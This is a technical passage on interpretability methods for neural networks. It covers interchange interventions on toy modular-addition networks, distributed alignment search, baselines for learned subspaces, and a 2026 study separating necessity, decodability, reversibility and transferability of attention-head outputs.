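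A fall in the effect at later layers can also be misleading. *What's in a Name?* (2026), which studies how far the language model OLMo-3-7B relies on affixes to interpret drug names, reports that swapping one learned direction had the strongest effect around layers 7 to 10. In Cheng and Zhang's experiment, replacing the example tokens worked best at layer 8 and hardly at all by layer 16. The information may still have existed in later layers, but attention could already have copied it to other positions. A sweep over layers should therefore cover positions too.

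### Replacing the feature with another input's

Restoration puts back a feature from the same input, so the restored feature never competes with support for another answer. An interchange intervention is a stricter test, in which the researcher runs the network on a base input, replaces one feature with its value from a source input, and compares the output with what the hypothesised algorithm would give after the same replacement.

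For example, let the base be 3 + 4 modulo 5 and the source 1 + 2. If we replace the base's feature for the first number with the source's, the algorithm should compute 1 + 4 and answer 0. The base's own answer is 2 and the source's is 3, so an edit that preserved the base's answer or copied the source's would fail.

Replacing the whole sum in the final state changes the prediction to the source's answer. In network A, replacing the wave of frequency 1 always has the same effect. In network B, the rest of the state still supports the base's answer after that replacement. When the two answers differ by 1, the base's answer scores 0.36 and the source's 0.14, so the output does not change. When they differ by 2, the scores are reversed and the network outputs the source's answer.

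| Result in the toy networks | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with frequency 1 removed from the table | 20% | 20% |
| Accuracy with the sum wave of frequency 1 removed from the final state | 20% | 100% |
| Accuracy with the table damaged and that sum wave restored | 100% | 100% |
| Swaps of that sum wave that produce the source's answer | 100% | 50% |

The swaps in the last row are between inputs with different answers. The version of network A with an extra ReLU layer computes the sum by a rule but ends with one active unit per answer. It would give the same four results as network B, so the experiments can locate a usable sum wave but can't show whether the network uses a rule or a lookup.

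In a network that uses five frequencies, swapping one may not change the answer, because the other four still support the original answer. If the base input's sum is s and the source input's is t, the Fourier solution still predicts that swapping frequency w will change the score for c in proportion to cos(w(t − c)) − cos(w(s − c)). A researcher can check this change for one frequency and then swap all five to see whether the answer changes.

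### Learning the subspace

Researchers can learn a feature's directions in a language model through interchange interventions with distributed alignment search, since they usually cannot derive them from a formula. Geiger and colleagues developed this method, and Juan and colleagues used it on Gemma 4 12B. As *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) describes it, the method rotates the base and source states with the same orthogonal matrix R, replaces k coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotates the result back. Training adjusts R while the model's weights stay fixed. Interchange accuracy is the share of replacements after which the model gives the output that the hypothesised algorithm predicts.

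Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, applied this to a comparison task. They gave each of 100 arbitrary words a secret value from 0 to 99 and trained language models to indicate whether the first of two words had the lower value. Suppose the base pair has values 30 and 50, and the source pair has values 70 and 90. The correct label is "true" for both pairs. Replacing the base pair's first value with the source pair's first value makes the comparison 70 < 50, so the label should change to "false".

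Using 1,000 such examples, they found a single direction in the first layer for which the replacement gave the predicted label 96% of the time. They conclude that the model stores word order along this direction and uses it. The result is more convincing because a search limited to one dimension has little freedom.

If the examples are random, an edit that did nothing would score about 67%, so the 96% should be compared with that figure rather than with zero. This is because the predicted label would differ from the base's label only when the second value lies between the two first values, which happens in about a third of cases. Their description of the search mentions neither a random direction nor a separate set of test examples, both of which would make the 96% easier to judge.

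#### The risk of a flexible search

A search with more freedom has a greater risk of finding a dormant path, like the one in the three-neuron model. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) cites a warning by Sutter and colleagues that any network can appear to implement any algorithm if the map between them can be arbitrarily complicated. It therefore restricts the search to linear subspaces and counts only the improvement over random subspaces and other baselines. It also tests the learned subspace on predictions that the search did not optimise, such as whether the subspace works for other types of content.

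Intervening on even a large linear subspace can fail to locate a feature. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a search for the carry in four-digit arithmetic in two versions of a language model. The learned subspaces covered just over half of the available dimensions, but replacing them produced the predicted answer in only 1.6% and 12.5% of held-out problems. The models may still have a carry feature that is spread over several positions or encoded nonlinearly, or the search may have missed the right directions.

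Random subspaces are a weak baseline for a trained subspace because they are not fitted to anything. A better baseline is a subspace trained in the same way to represent the variable a rival hypothesis proposes. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) made this comparison in models that decide which of two quantities is larger. Subspaces trained to represent the difference in numbers and the difference in units changed the models' decisions more than subspaces trained to represent the overall size of each quantity.

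An average score can also hide where a hypothesis fails. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes linking two inputs if the replacement works in both directions, then looking for groups in which almost all inputs are linked. For the sum wave in network B, where the average score is 50%, this method would link inputs whose answers differ by 2 but not those whose answers differ by 1.

### Four properties that come apart

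It would be convenient if passing some of these tests guaranteed passing the others. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, argues from experiments on attention heads in three language models that it does not. He distinguishes four properties:

- **Necessity:** removing the head's output damages the behaviour.
- **Decodability:** a probe can read information about the task from that output.
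- **Reversibility:** putting the original output back repairs the damage on the same prompt.
- **Transferability:** moving the output to another prompt makes the model perform the source prompt's computation there. Quirke also calls this interventional generalisability.

In Qwen2.5-7B, removing a set of five heads that mattered for adding and subtracting clock times lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on those problems and by at most 0.486 on other kinds of task. Probes could decode the task from the heads. Restoring the most important head's output at the prompt's tokens gave a recovered share of 0.82.

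Quirke then moved this head's output from an addition prompt to a matched subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the answer that addition would give by 1.209, but using the output from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338. The head's output therefore changed the scores in general and did not carry the instruction to add.

Restoration at the prompt's tokens had worked in eight cases, with recovered shares between 0.82 and 1.04, but he found no clean transfer in any of them. The transfer's effect was close to zero, in the wrong direction, or no larger than a control's.

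The models may still have a transferable state despite the eight failures, because Quirke ran the full set of controls in only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task family, and tested attention heads, not MLPs or directions in the whole hidden state. The method can detect some transferable states. In a small transformer trained to add and subtract modulo 10, adding a learned direction made the network switch operation in 94% of trials, compared with 33% for the strongest control. But this worked in only one of three training runs, because the other two networks had not formed such a compact direction.

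The failures also concern which operation a model performs, whereas the sum wave in modular addition represents a value. A head that cannot transfer "add" to a subtraction prompt might still transfer the number 7 to another sum. Quirke's results are a reason to run the replacement test even after removal and restoration have succeeded, but they do not imply that a sum wave would fail it.
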